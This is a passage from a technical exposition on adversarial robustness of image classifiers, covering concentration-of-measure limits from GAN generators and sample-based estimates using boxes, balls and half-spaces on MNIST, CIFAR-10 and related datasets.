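Like the cube theorem, the bound applies to the labels people give. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and takes very long codes as input. They see no contradiction with codes of 100 dimensions, because their limits on robustness are still large there.

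### Changes that stay on the generator's output

An attacker may be restricted to turning one generated image into another, or may be free to alter the pixels in any way. A free attacker can also make any change available to a restricted one, so an upper limit on robustness to restricted attacks also applies to free attacks. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the two kinds of robustness differ by at most a factor of two if the classifier is modified to replace each input with the nearest generated image and label that instead. If an attacker moves a generated image x to x′, the generated image nearest to x′ is no further from x′ than x is, so its distance from x is at most twice the distance from x to x′. To change the label, a free attacker must therefore move the image at least half as far as a restricted attacker would.

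The experiments used generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of colour photographs of house numbers. The generators were DCGANs, an early type of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator is trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. The table shows the distance within which a quarter of generated images change label, as a percentage of the average length of a code or an image.

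| Classifier | Test error | Change to the code | Change along the generator's output | Any change to the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **SVHN: limit** | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| **CIFAR-10: limit** | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
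| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The limit for codes needs no smoothness constant, and ResNet-101 comes within a factor of 2.4 of it. For changes along the generator's output, the factor is 12. Most of the difference between the two factors probably comes from the smoothness condition, which assumes the greatest stretch the generator can produce near a code, but an attacker can pick a direction with less stretch. Fawzi and colleagues likewise suspect that their limit for images is not tight.

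For unrestricted changes, the robustness of the best CIFAR-10 network is one-fiftieth of the limit. A tenth of the length of a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 distance of about 3 if lengths were measured with pixel values from 0 to 1. If they were measured with values from −1 to 1, the usual output range of such generators, the distance is about 1.4 on the 0-to-1 scale. Both distances are well above the usual budget of 0.5, at which the calculation guarantees a successful attack on fewer than a quarter of images.

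The ordinary Wide ResNet is 30 times more robust to changes that stay within the generator's output than to unrestricted changes. Giving each image the label the network assigns to the nearest generated image should therefore raise robustness to unrestricted changes from 0.020% to at least 0.29%, but finding the nearest image is hard. Another group later found that searching a larger generator's codes often failed to get close even to images that generator had made.

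### One generator per class

That group, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, used generators that take a class label along with the code, which in effect gives each class its own generator. A single smooth generator has to pass gradually from cats to trucks, so it produces images in between. Separate generators do not, and the classes can lie far apart. A perfect classifier may then have no adversarial examples at all, so the limit has to start from an error rate again. For classifiers that get at least a share α of every class wrong, it is

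intrinsic robustness ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

plus a small allowance for codes where the smoothness condition fails. L is now the largest of the classes' constants.

Conditioning on the class also makes the constants smaller, because images vary less within a class than between classes. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues estimated a constant of 27 for a single generator, but their published limits imply that the largest constant is about 11 with separate generators for each class. They add that with a constant of 27, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues is vacuous for ε below 3. This holds for the simplified formula, but the full sum over ten equal classes still guarantees 18% at ε = 3.

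They built two datasets entirely from generated images. One contains handwritten digits from a generator called ACGAN. The other, ImageNet10, contains pictures from BigGAN, then the leading class-conditional GAN, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and drawn from ten ImageNet classes chosen to match those of CIFAR-10. They trained classifiers on these images with three robust training methods, including adversarial training, and attacked them on new images from the same generators. This comparison is cleaner than in the earlier experiments, which trained networks on real images but attacked them on generated ones. To compute the limits, they set α to 1.5% for the digits and 15% for ImageNet10, close to the error rates of their best networks.

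| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Limit on robustness | Best robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated MNIST | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Generated MNIST | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Generated MNIST | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet10 | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet10 | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet10 | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

These limits fall short of 100% mostly because of ordinary errors. On ImageNet10, a classifier with 15% error could have a robust accuracy of at most 85%, and concentration lowers this limit by only 5 points, to about 80%, at ε = 3. The best network lost more than 55 points to an attack of that size. A classifier whose errors fell in as few classes as possible would have a slightly higher limit, about 84%.

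### Whether the smoothness constant is too loose

A gap of this size could mean that the networks are poor or that the limit is too high. The method of estimating L, however, makes the limit too low. For each of 1,000 random codes, Zhang and colleagues compared the image with those from 2,000 random neighbours and recorded the greatest stretch. In 120 dimensions, even the best-aligned of 2,000 random directions typically captures only about a third of the stretch along any particular direction, so the true L could be several times larger than the estimate. Tripling L would raise the ImageNet10 limit at ε = 3 from 80% to about 83.5%. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the greatest stretch by gradient ascent, which is more thorough but can also miss it, and they used only 100 codes.

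Even a correct constant can give a loose limit, because it is set by the places where the generator stretches distances most. The ImageNet10 limits imply a constant of about 15. Two random 120-dimensional codes are about 15 apart, and two unrelated photographs of this size are about 20 apart, or 40 if pixel values run from −1 to 1. The generator therefore stretches long distances by a factor of less than 3. This factor understates the stretch over short distances, because the surface of images curves. But if the factor were 3 everywhere, the limit at ε = 3 would be about 51% instead of 80%.

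Zhang and colleagues tested how loose the limit is by restricting attacks on their networks to images the generator can produce. For any network with risk of at least α, one can define a classifier that makes the same mistakes on generated images and none on other inputs. Only the restricted attacks can succeed against it. Intrinsic robustness therefore lies between this classifier's robustness and the computed limit. In their experiments, the networks were much more robust to the restricted attacks than to unrestricted ones, and on ImageNet10 their robustness to the restricted attacks came close to the limit.

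If the attacks were nearly as strong as possible, the limit is fairly tight and the networks are mainly vulnerable to inputs that the generator never produces. But searching through codes is difficult. On ImageNet10 the researchers had to start each search from the code that produced the image, and a stronger search might find more errors and lower that bound.

### From generated images to real ones

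Prescott and colleagues object that such limits hold only for the simulated distribution, which may differ from the real one. Fawzi and colleagues have a theorem for imperfect generators. If generated images can be paired with real ones so that the two images in a pair are a distance w apart on average, then the limit on the average distance to a change of label rises by at most w when it is applied to real images. The resulting limit can be informative about a perturbation budget of 0.5 only if w is smaller than 0.5, and Fawzi and colleagues did not measure w.

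A generator's smoothness can make its images more concentrated than real ones. If the data form two equal Gaussian clusters whose centres are 6 standard deviations apart, Salmona and colleagues' results imply that a generator needs a Lipschitz constant at least 90 times as large as for a single cluster. At 10 standard deviations, the factor is about 270,000. When they trained generators on two well-separated clusters, a GAN lost parts of the data, and a variational autoencoder (another common type of generator) filled the gap with points that did not belong there. These points connect regions that are separate in the real data, which makes the computed limit too strict. Class-conditional generators avoid this problem between classes but not within them. Salmona and colleagues regard it as an open problem whether natural images form separate clusters.

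Some evidence suggests that GAN images are simpler than photographs. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (Ghane, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which a linear classifier performed the same on GAN images as on a matching mixture of Gaussians. This equivalence did not hold for real CIFAR-10 images.

Generated images could also be less concentrated than real ones. *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (Krusinga, Shah and colleagues, 2019) computed the probability density of GAN images from how much the generator expands volume around each latent code. The least likely of 50,000 generated images were highly irregular. If such failures lie far from all other images, a classifier could confine its errors to them and lose little robustness, and there might be no equivalent among real photographs.

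The same densities are relevant to the density ceiling U. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 assigned MNIST digits higher densities than most CIFAR-10 images, although it would hardly ever generate a digit. Krusinga and colleagues explain that plain, smooth pictures occupy a region of very high density but such tiny volume that it contains almost none of the probability. A ceiling set by that region would be far above the density of typical photographs. Krusinga and colleagues did not compute a limit on robustness.

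Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided the generator altogether by estimating the concentration function from real images.

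## Measuring concentration from samples with boxes and balls

Estimating h from real images is hard for two reasons. First, researchers don't know the probability distribution behind the images and have only a sample from it (70,000 images in MNIST and 60,000 in CIFAR-10). Second, h is the smallest expansion among all sets of probability at least α, and there are far too many such sets to try.

The share of sample images inside a set can stand in for the set's probability under the unknown distribution only if the choice of sets is restricted. Otherwise, you could pick 1% of the images and let the error region consist of exactly those points. Hardly any other image lies within a small ε of them, so the region doesn't seem to expand, and the estimate of h comes out at α. The same would happen with a sample of high-dimensional Gaussian data, for which the exact formula gives rapid expansion.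 The estimate is worthless because a new digit will almost never coincide with one in the sample, so the region has practically no probability under the true distribution.

### A half-space far from most digits

In an appendix to their 2018 paper on concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues dealt with both obstacles simply. They considered only half-spaces, chose one using MNIST's training images, and measured it on the separate test images.

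To find a half-space far from most digits, they used principal component analysis to identify the direction in which the data vary most. They placed a flat boundary at right angles to this direction and moved it outwards until 1% of the training images lay beyond it. The half-space also contained 1% of the test images, and the average ℓ2 distance from a test digit to it was 6.59. Two random digits are about 10 apart. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network, which got only 0.7% of digits wrong, but the average distance from a digit to the network's nearest error was 1.3. The half-space is therefore a larger error region than the network's, but is on average about five times as far from a digit.

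The half-space's direction matters a lot, because most of the variation in MNIST is along the first 100 of its 784 principal directions. When Gilmer and colleagues turned the half-space to face a direction with little variation, the average distance to it was only 0.084, even though its probability was now 0.0001. If MNIST varied equally in all directions, like a spherical Gaussian with the same total variance, every half-space of probability 0.01 would be about 0.6 from a typical digit.

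They also looked at the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its error rate was 1.4%, twice that of the ordinary network, but the average distance to an error was about 5.0. Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller. Still, adversarial training seems to have moved the errors much further away without making them rarer, which would hardly be possible under the theorem about spheres.

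An average distance is a crude measure because it doesn't show what share of the digits an attacker with a given budget could move into the error region. Gilmer and colleagues also had no reason to think a half-space is the best error region for MNIST, and they suggested looking for better ones.

### Sets that stay simple when they expand

In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues turned this kind of search into a general method. Choose a collection G of sets, and write μ̂(A) for the share of sample images that fall in a set A. The estimate is

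ĥ = the smallest μ̂(A(ε)) among all sets A in G with μ̂(A) ≥ α.

How well this works depends on how flexible the collection is. Let φ be an upper limit on the probability that, in a sample of m images, any set in G has a sample share that differs from its true probability by δ or more. Let φ′ be the same for the expansions of those sets. If h_G is the smallest expansion among the sets in G under the true distribution, then with probability at least 1 − 2(φ + φ′),

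h_G(α − δ, ε) − δ ≤ ĥ ≤ h_G(α + δ, ε) + δ.

Both φ and φ′ must be small because the estimate relies on two counts, one of the images in the set and one of the images in its expansion. Either count could be wrong by chance, and a search through many sets will favour those whose expansions look small by chance.

A simple collection of sets can become complicated when each set is expanded. In learning theory, a collection is simple if its sets cannot pick out every possible selection from more than a few points. Suppose each possible selection of images has its own set of tiny regions, one right beside each selected image, and no two sets overlap. Because the sets are disjoint, the collection is as simple as it could be. But expanding each set by ε adds the selected images, so the expanded sets can pick out any selection of images.

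This problem rules out some natural choices, such as regions defined by neural networks. Researchers have bounded the complexity of the regions that a network of a given size can define, but not the complexity of their expansions. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such regions anyway and found that the results on training images did not hold for new images.

Regions built from boxes or balls avoid the problem because they keep the same form when expanded. A box (the paper's term is hyperrectangle) contains all images in which each pixel value lies between its own lower and upper limits. For ℓ∞ attacks, the error region is everything outside a group of T boxes, and expanding it by ε moves every side of every box inwards by ε. For ℓ2 attacks, the error region is the inside of T balls, and expanding it by ε adds ε to each radius.

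### What the convergence theorem guarantees

With only a few boxes, the collection may not include any set close to the best one. With many boxes, chance has more room to mislead the search. The main theorem shows that both problems disappear in the limit: if T grows without end and the sample contains at least T⁴ images, the estimate converges to the true h with probability 1, provided that h does not jump at the chosen α. The argument for boxes in d dimensions runs as follows:

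1. The flexibility of the collection, measured by its VC dimension (the largest number of points from which its sets can pick out every selection), is of the order of d · T · log T.
2. A standard inequality then limits the probability that any sample share is off by δ or more to 8 · exp(d · T · log T · log m − mδ²/128).
3. Set δ = 1/T and m = T⁴. The negative term in the exponent grows like T², while the positive one grows only slightly faster than T. The probability of an error falls so quickly that, with probability 1, only finitely many of the estimates are off by more than the theorem allows.
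4. As T grows, groups of boxes can approximate any set as closely as you like, so h_G approaches h.

The same proof works for balls. Mahloujifar and colleagues add that a sample of about T² images can also be enough, but with slower convergence.

No real dataset is anywhere near large enough for this guarantee to be useful. For ten boxes and images of MNIST's size, it would take about 600 billion images for the inequality in step 2 to guarantee accuracy to within one percentage point. The theorem also applies to the exact minimum over the collection, which is too hard to compute, so the researchers used approximate searches. Prescott and colleagues point out that these searches are not guaranteed to find the minimum.

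In practice, the evidence comes from the test images. Once a search has found a region, anyone can count the test images in the region and in its expansion, and those counts can be trusted without the theorem. With 10,000 test images, a share of 18% has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues used the test images to choose T, which makes their figures slightly too low, but choosing one number can't have changed them much.

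### Searching with boxes

An error region should keep away from crowded parts of the image space, because if it comes within ε of a dense cluster, its expansion quickly takes in the whole cluster. The ℓ∞ algorithm therefore puts boxes around the dense clusters and uses what is left over as the error region:

1. For each training image, compute the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, using the sum of the differences in all pixel values. A short distance means that the image is in a crowded part of the space.
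2. Take the share q of images with the shortest distances and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard method that assigns each image to the nearest of T centres, moves each centre to the middle of its images, and repeats.
3. Cover each cluster with the smallest box around its centre that contains all its images.
4. Widen every box by ε on all sides. The error region is everything outside the widened boxes.
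5. Count the images outside the widened boxes, which gives the size of the region, and those outside the original boxes, which gives the size of its expansion.
6. Repeat with other values of q to find the largest one for which the region still contains a share α of the images.

The count in step 5 cannot understate the expansion, because a point inside an original box is at least ε away from everything outside the widened box. It can overstate the expansion where boxes overlap, because some points outside the original boxes may also be out of the attacker's reach.

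The researchers set α to 1% for MNIST and 5% for the other datasets. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table shows results on test images, averaged over ten runs with different random starts. On CIFAR-10 with 40 boxes, computing the neighbour distances took 76 minutes on a server with 32 processors, and the remaining steps took about two hours.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Boxes | Error region | After expansion |
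| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5 | 1.23% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 10 | 1.11% | 5.89% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10 | 1.21% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 20 | 6.05% | 13.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 75 | 5.28% | 28.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 10 | 5.92% | 11.56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 6.13% | 18.87% |
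| SVHN | 0.01 | 10 | 8.83% | 10.17% |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 10 | 8.55% | 13.82% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the search put its 40 boxes around the densest 73% of the training images. The widened boxes contain 94% of the test images, and the original boxes 82%. A classifier that misclassified exactly the images outside the widened boxes would therefore have a risk of 5.94% and an adversarial risk of at most 18.13%.

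Boxes do not fit photographs very well. At 16/255, the region expands to cover 19.8% of the training images but 28.8% of the test images, and at 8/255 the figures are 13.7% and 18.1%. Each box is just large enough to hold its cluster's training images, so a new image falls outside the box if even one of its 3,072 values is out of range. Adding boxes makes this worse, because each then holds fewer images. On MNIST, with at most ten boxes, the training and test figures are almost the same.

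### Searching with balls

For ℓ2 attacks, the algorithm places balls one at a time, each centred on a training image. For every possible centre, it tries a range of radii and counts the new images the ball would add to the region and to its expansion. It keeps the ball with the smallest difference between the two counts, which favours balls with few images just outside their surface. A minimum size for each ball ensures that together they contain a share α of the images. The algorithm never moves a ball once it is placed, so it can miss the best combination. Its running time grows with the square of the number of images.

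Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the balls with half-spaces chosen using Gilmer and colleagues' method. They converted the ℓ∞ budgets to ℓ2 budgets using the formula √(d/π) · ε, which gives an ℓ2 ball roughly the same volume as the corresponding ℓ∞ cube. Each entry shows the share of test images in the region before and after expansion.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Half-space | Balls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
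| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% |

On MNIST, 20 balls grow about half as much as the half-space. On CIFAR-10, the half-space grows slightly less than five balls at every budget, by 1.20 points versus 1.44 at ε = 0.98.

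For CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.49, almost exactly the usual ℓ2 budget, the region grows by only 0.69 points, from 5.14% to 5.83%, far below the 64% that independent Gaussian pixel values would give. For CIFAR-10 and ℓ2 distance, this largely answers the question that Mahloujifar and his earlier co-authors left open in 2018, since h stays close to α within the usual budget. Results for SVHN are similar, with a region of 7.30% growing to 8.16% at ε = 0.63. For Fashion-MNIST, the region grows more, from 4.99% to 16.23%, but at a much larger budget of ε = 3.16.

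### Why the estimates can err in only one direction

Because h is a minimum, any single set gives an upper limit on it. For every set A with probability at least α,

α ≤ h(α, ε) ≤ μ(A(ε)).

Because the CIFAR-10 region expands to 18.13%, h(0.05, 8/255) lies between 5% and about 18%. Concentration therefore cannot rule out a classifier with 5% error and 82% robustness, although this does not show that any training method could produce one.

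A high figure would prove much less. If the best region a search found expanded to 90%, the data might be concentrated, but it might also be that the slowest-growing set is not a group of boxes, or that the search missed a better group. To show that concentration forces classifiers to be vulnerable, you would need to rule out a slower-growing set of any shape, which no search through examples can do. Prescott and colleagues divide the error in such estimates into three parts, which come from the restricted collection of sets, the finite sample and the imperfect search. Sampling error can go either way and is small with enough test images, but the other two can only make the estimate too high. They later confirmed this on Gaussian data, where the formula gives the right answer and the box search's estimate was far too high.

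The limits computed from image generators are lower bounds on h, but only for generated images. For real images, the sampling method gives no lower bound except α.

Mahloujifar and colleagues state that their figures are an upper bound on the concentration function, but they also present them as an estimated lower bound on the adversarial risk of existing classifiers. The second description would be correct only if the search had found the best possible region.

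The estimates also apply only to the datasets the researchers used. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues object that MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only low-resolution images, and that the measurements do not show how concentration changes as the resolution of the same pictures increases.

### Comparison with trained classifiers

Mahloujifar and colleagues repeated the search with α set to the error rate of the network they were comparing, because a region that contains 5% of images is not a fair standard for a network that misclassifies 12.7%. The two ℓ∞ networks are from Mądry and colleagues, and Schott and colleagues designed the ℓ2 network for robustness on MNIST.

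| Dataset and budget | Network's risk | Network's adversarial risk | Error region | After expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, 0.3 | 1.20% | 10.70% | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.70% | 52.96% | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| MNIST, ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.00% | 20.00% | 1.08% | 2.12% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the network's error by 40 points. Since h is at most 29.21%, concentration can account for no more than about 17 of those points. For the ℓ2 network on MNIST, concentration can account for about 1 point out of 19.

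The true gaps are probably larger, since later attacks found more errors. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested about 50 published networks with a combination of four attacks and nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, so its adversarial risk is at least 55.96%. The robust accuracy of their MNIST network fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, and an attack on the public leaderboard of the *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) had lowered it to 88.00% by August 2021.

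Better networks have not closed the gap either. Of the networks that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the most robust had a risk of 8.9% and an adversarial risk of 27.1%. That increase is 18 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for the region of balls. The search was for a region of 5%, not 9%, but a slightly larger region is unlikely to grow 26 times as much. At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, several networks on RobustBench now have a robust accuracy of 68% to 70%, well below the 82% that the boxes show is compatible with concentration.

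Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is "not the sole reason" for the vulnerability of existing classifiers. They write that either there is room for more robust classifiers or something else prevents training methods from finding them. The figures for CIFAR-10 and for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST support this conclusion well, because the conclusion requires only an upper limit on h.

Their other conclusion is much weaker. Because 10.70% is close to 8.28%, they suggest that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is already close to the intrinsic robustness. But 8.28% is only an upper limit, and the true h could be anywhere from 1.2% to 8.28%. The small gap could equally mean that boxes are a poor choice of set for MNIST. Prescott and colleagues have since found a region of 1.25% that expands to only 1.75% at the same budget.

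## Tighter estimates with half-spaces

Mahloujifar and colleagues used boxes and balls to estimate the concentration function, but could not tell how far their estimates were above the true values. In 2021, Prescott and colleagues returned to half-spaces, which Gilmer and colleagues had tried on MNIST with ℓ2 distance. Prescott's group extended the Gaussian inequality to data that vary more in some directions than in others, and used the result to guide a search for half-spaces that expand slowly in real image data.

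### A Gaussian that varies unequally

Any Gaussian distribution can be made by stretching, rotating and shifting the standard one. A random point from it can be written as x = θ + Sz, where z is a standard Gaussian point, θ is the mean and S is the matrix that does the stretching (the square root of the covariance matrix). The ℓₚ distance between two points is the pth root of the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, each raised to the power p. With p = 2 this is the ℓ2 distance, and as p grows it approaches the ℓ∞ distance. ‖S‖ₚ is the greatest factor by which S can multiply a vector's ℓₚ length.

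For every p from 2 upwards, including ∞, and every set A, Prescott and colleagues prove that

μ(A(ε)) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ(A)) + ε/‖S‖ₚ).

The proof has two steps:

1. Take the standard Gaussian first. When p is at least 2, the ℓₚ distance between two points is never greater than the ℓ2 distance. An attacker with an ℓₚ budget of ε can therefore make every change that an ℓ2 budget of ε allows, and the older inequality carries over.
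2. Moving z by ε/‖S‖ₚ moves x by at most ε. This is the argument that passed concentration through an image generator, with the matrix S in place of the generator.

For ℓ2 distance, ‖S‖₂ is the standard deviation of the data in the direction where they vary most. Call it σ₁. A half-space facing that direction expands exactly as slowly as the bound allows, so

h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ₁).

Neither the number of dimensions nor the spread in any other direction appears in this formula.

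For p above 2, Prescott and colleagues show that a half-space attains the bound when the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1. The half-space must depend on a single coordinate, because a change to one coordinate has the same length in every ℓₚ distance. They leave other cases open, partly because ‖S‖ₚ is hard even to approximate unless p is 1, 2 or ∞.

A small change to the proof settles the ℓ∞ case for every Gaussian. Measure z in ℓ2 and x in ℓ∞. If z moves by a distance t, each pixel value changes by at most t times that pixel's standard deviation. Let τ be the standard deviation of the most variable pixel. Then

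h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/τ),

and the half-space that depends only on that pixel attains it. Correlations between pixels make no difference under ℓ∞ distance, whereas under ℓ2 distance they can change the answer enormously.

### Why half-spaces are easy to measure

A half-space is the set of points with w·x + b ≤ 0. Here w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, scaled to have length 1, and w·x is the weighted sum of the values. For a point outside the half-space, the ℓₚ distance to it is

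(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and ‖w‖_q is the length of w measured in ℓ_q. For ℓ2 attacks the denominator is 1. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of the absolute weights, since the attacker's best move is to shift every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction lowers w·x. In a CIFAR-10 image, that sum is 1 if the half-space depends on one value and about 55 if it depends equally on all 3,072.

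Expanding a half-space therefore gives another half-space, with b reduced by ε‖w‖_q. You can count the images in it exactly, whereas the count for boxes is only an upper limit when the boxes overlap.

Half-spaces are also a simple collection of sets. A sample on the order of d · log d/δ² is enough to estimate their smallest expansion to within δ in d dimensions. For T boxes or balls, the sample must be about T · log T times as large. With the constants in the proof, estimating the expansion of half-spaces to within one percentage point still takes nearly 6 billion images of MNIST's size. This is about a hundredth of the number needed for ten boxes, but the practical evidence again has to come from counting images that the search did not use.

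The disadvantage of half-spaces is that the estimate converges to the true h only if some half-space is optimal, whereas with enough boxes and data it converges for almost any distribution. Zhang and Evans later proved that a half-space is also optimal, under ℓ2 distance, for an equal mixture of two round Gaussian clusters with the same spread. This is not true for MNIST under ℓ2 distance, where the balls used by Mahloujifar and colleagues grew more slowly than a half-space facing the direction of greatest variance.

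### Searching for a direction

For Gaussian data, a half-space of probability α with weights w expands to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε‖w‖_q/s(w)),

where s(w) is the standard deviation of the data along w. A good direction therefore combines a large s(w) with a small ‖w‖_q. Under ℓ2 distance only s(w) matters. Under ℓ∞ distance the two aims conflict if the data vary most in a direction that involves many pixels at once. Prescott and colleagues' algorithm looks for a compromise:

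1. Compute the principal components of the training images. These are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the data vary along them.
2. Take each component in turn, raise its weights to some power while keeping their signs, and rescale the result to length 1. The first power leaves the component as it was. Higher powers make the largest weight dominate, so the direction turns towards the axis of a single pixel.
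3. Set b so that a share α of the training images falls inside the half-space.
4. Count the training images in the expansion.
5. Keep the half-space with the smallest count, over all components and powers, and measure it on separate test images.

A two-pixel example shows why the powers are needed. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2 along the first principal component, (0.8, 0.6), and 1 along the second, (−0.6, 0.8). Let α be 5% and ε be 1. The table shows the first component as the power increases.

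| Power | Weights | Standard deviation along w | Sum of weights | After ℓ2 expansion | After ℓ∞ expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.60) | 2.00 | 1.40 | 12.6% | 17.2% |
| 2 | (0.87, 0.49) | 1.99 | 1.36 | 12.7% | 16.9% |
| 5 | (0.97, 0.23) | 1.88 | 1.20 | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 10 | (0.998, 0.056) | 1.75 | 1.05 | 14.1% | 14.8% |
| very high | (1, 0) | 1.71 | 1.00 | 14.5% | 14.5% |

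The principal component is the best direction against an ℓ2 attacker, and the axis is best against an ℓ∞ attacker. The second component leads to the other axis, where the ℓ∞ figure is 17.1%, so the search would keep the half-space that depends only on the first pixel. By the ℓ∞ formula above, no set of any shape can have a figure below 14.5% here. The published inequality guarantees only 12.0%, because it uses ‖S‖∞ (2.12) instead of the largest pixel standard deviation (1.71).

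Pixel values in real images do not follow a bell curve, so the best direction may lie between a component and an axis. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find that direction, but it is fast because each candidate requires only one pass through the data.

### A test with a known answer

Prescott and colleagues first ran both methods on points drawn from the standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, with ℓ∞ distance and ε = 1. For this distribution, the formula gives the true answer of 25.95% for α = 5% and 84.13% for α = 50%.

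| α | True h | Half-spaces | Boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 25.95% | 5.20% → 26.37% | 6.21% → 89.75% |
| 50% | 84.13% | 49.98% → 84.18% | no region short of 100% |

The half-space search was off by less than half a percentage point, mostly because its region held slightly more than 5% of the points. About 1,000 training points were enough to come within one percentage point of the true value. The search needed the powers to do this well. A principal component of such data is close to a random direction, and the absolute values of its weights sum to about 22, so an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 1 could push almost every point into a half-space facing that way.

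This test favours half-spaces, because one of them is known to be the best set. It shows that the half-space search works and needs little data, but not whether half-spaces are a good choice for photographs. It is stronger evidence against the box search, which could also have found the optimal region, since the area outside a very large box that cuts off the data on only one side is in effect a half-space. The box search missed the optimum by 64 percentage points because it fits its boxes closely around clusters, and this Gaussian has none.

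### Results on images

For the image datasets, Prescott and colleagues used the same values of α and ε as Mahloujifar and colleagues, all with ℓ∞ distance. They ran the search on half of each dataset, measured the result on the other half, and averaged over five random splits. The last column repeats the earlier results with boxes.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Half-space | After expansion | Boxes after expansion |
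| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.22% | 1.35% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.24% | 1.52% | 5.89% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.27% | 1.98% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.14% | 5.28% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 5.22% | 5.68% | 13.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% | 28.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 5.33% | 6.04% | 11.56% |
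| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 5.34% | 6.82% | 14.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5.24% | 8.01% | 18.87% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5.23% | 5.56% | 10.17% |

(Prescott and colleagues print 17.46% for boxes on Fashion-MNIST at 0.3, which is the earlier paper's figure for training images.)

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the half-space grows by about 1 percentage point, compared with 12 for the boxes. Concentration therefore allows a classifier with 5% error to reach 93.7% robustness, up from about 82% with the boxes. Zhang and Evans repeated the search with other error rates. For classifiers that get 8% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, they estimated a robustness limit of about 90%, only around 2 points below the 92% maximum set by the error rate alone.

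On MNIST, the new figures overturn Mahloujifar and colleagues' suggestion that Mądry and colleagues' network, with an adversarial risk of 10.70% at ε = 0.3, was close to the intrinsic limit. A half-space of 1.25%, slightly larger than the network's error region, expands to only 1.75%. Concentration can therefore account for about half a point of the 9.5 points that the attack added to the network's error. The network's risk was close to the boxes' 8.28% by coincidence, since the boxes gave a loose estimate of the limit and the network was well short of the actual limit.

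### How much error can remain

Prescott and colleagues write the three parts of the error in such an estimate as a sum. Let h be the true value, h_G the smallest expansion among the sets in the chosen collection G, and ĥ_G the same minimum computed from a sample. If the search returns a region whose expansion holds a share r of the sample, then

r − h = (h_G − h) + (ĥ_G − h_G) + (r − ĥ_G).

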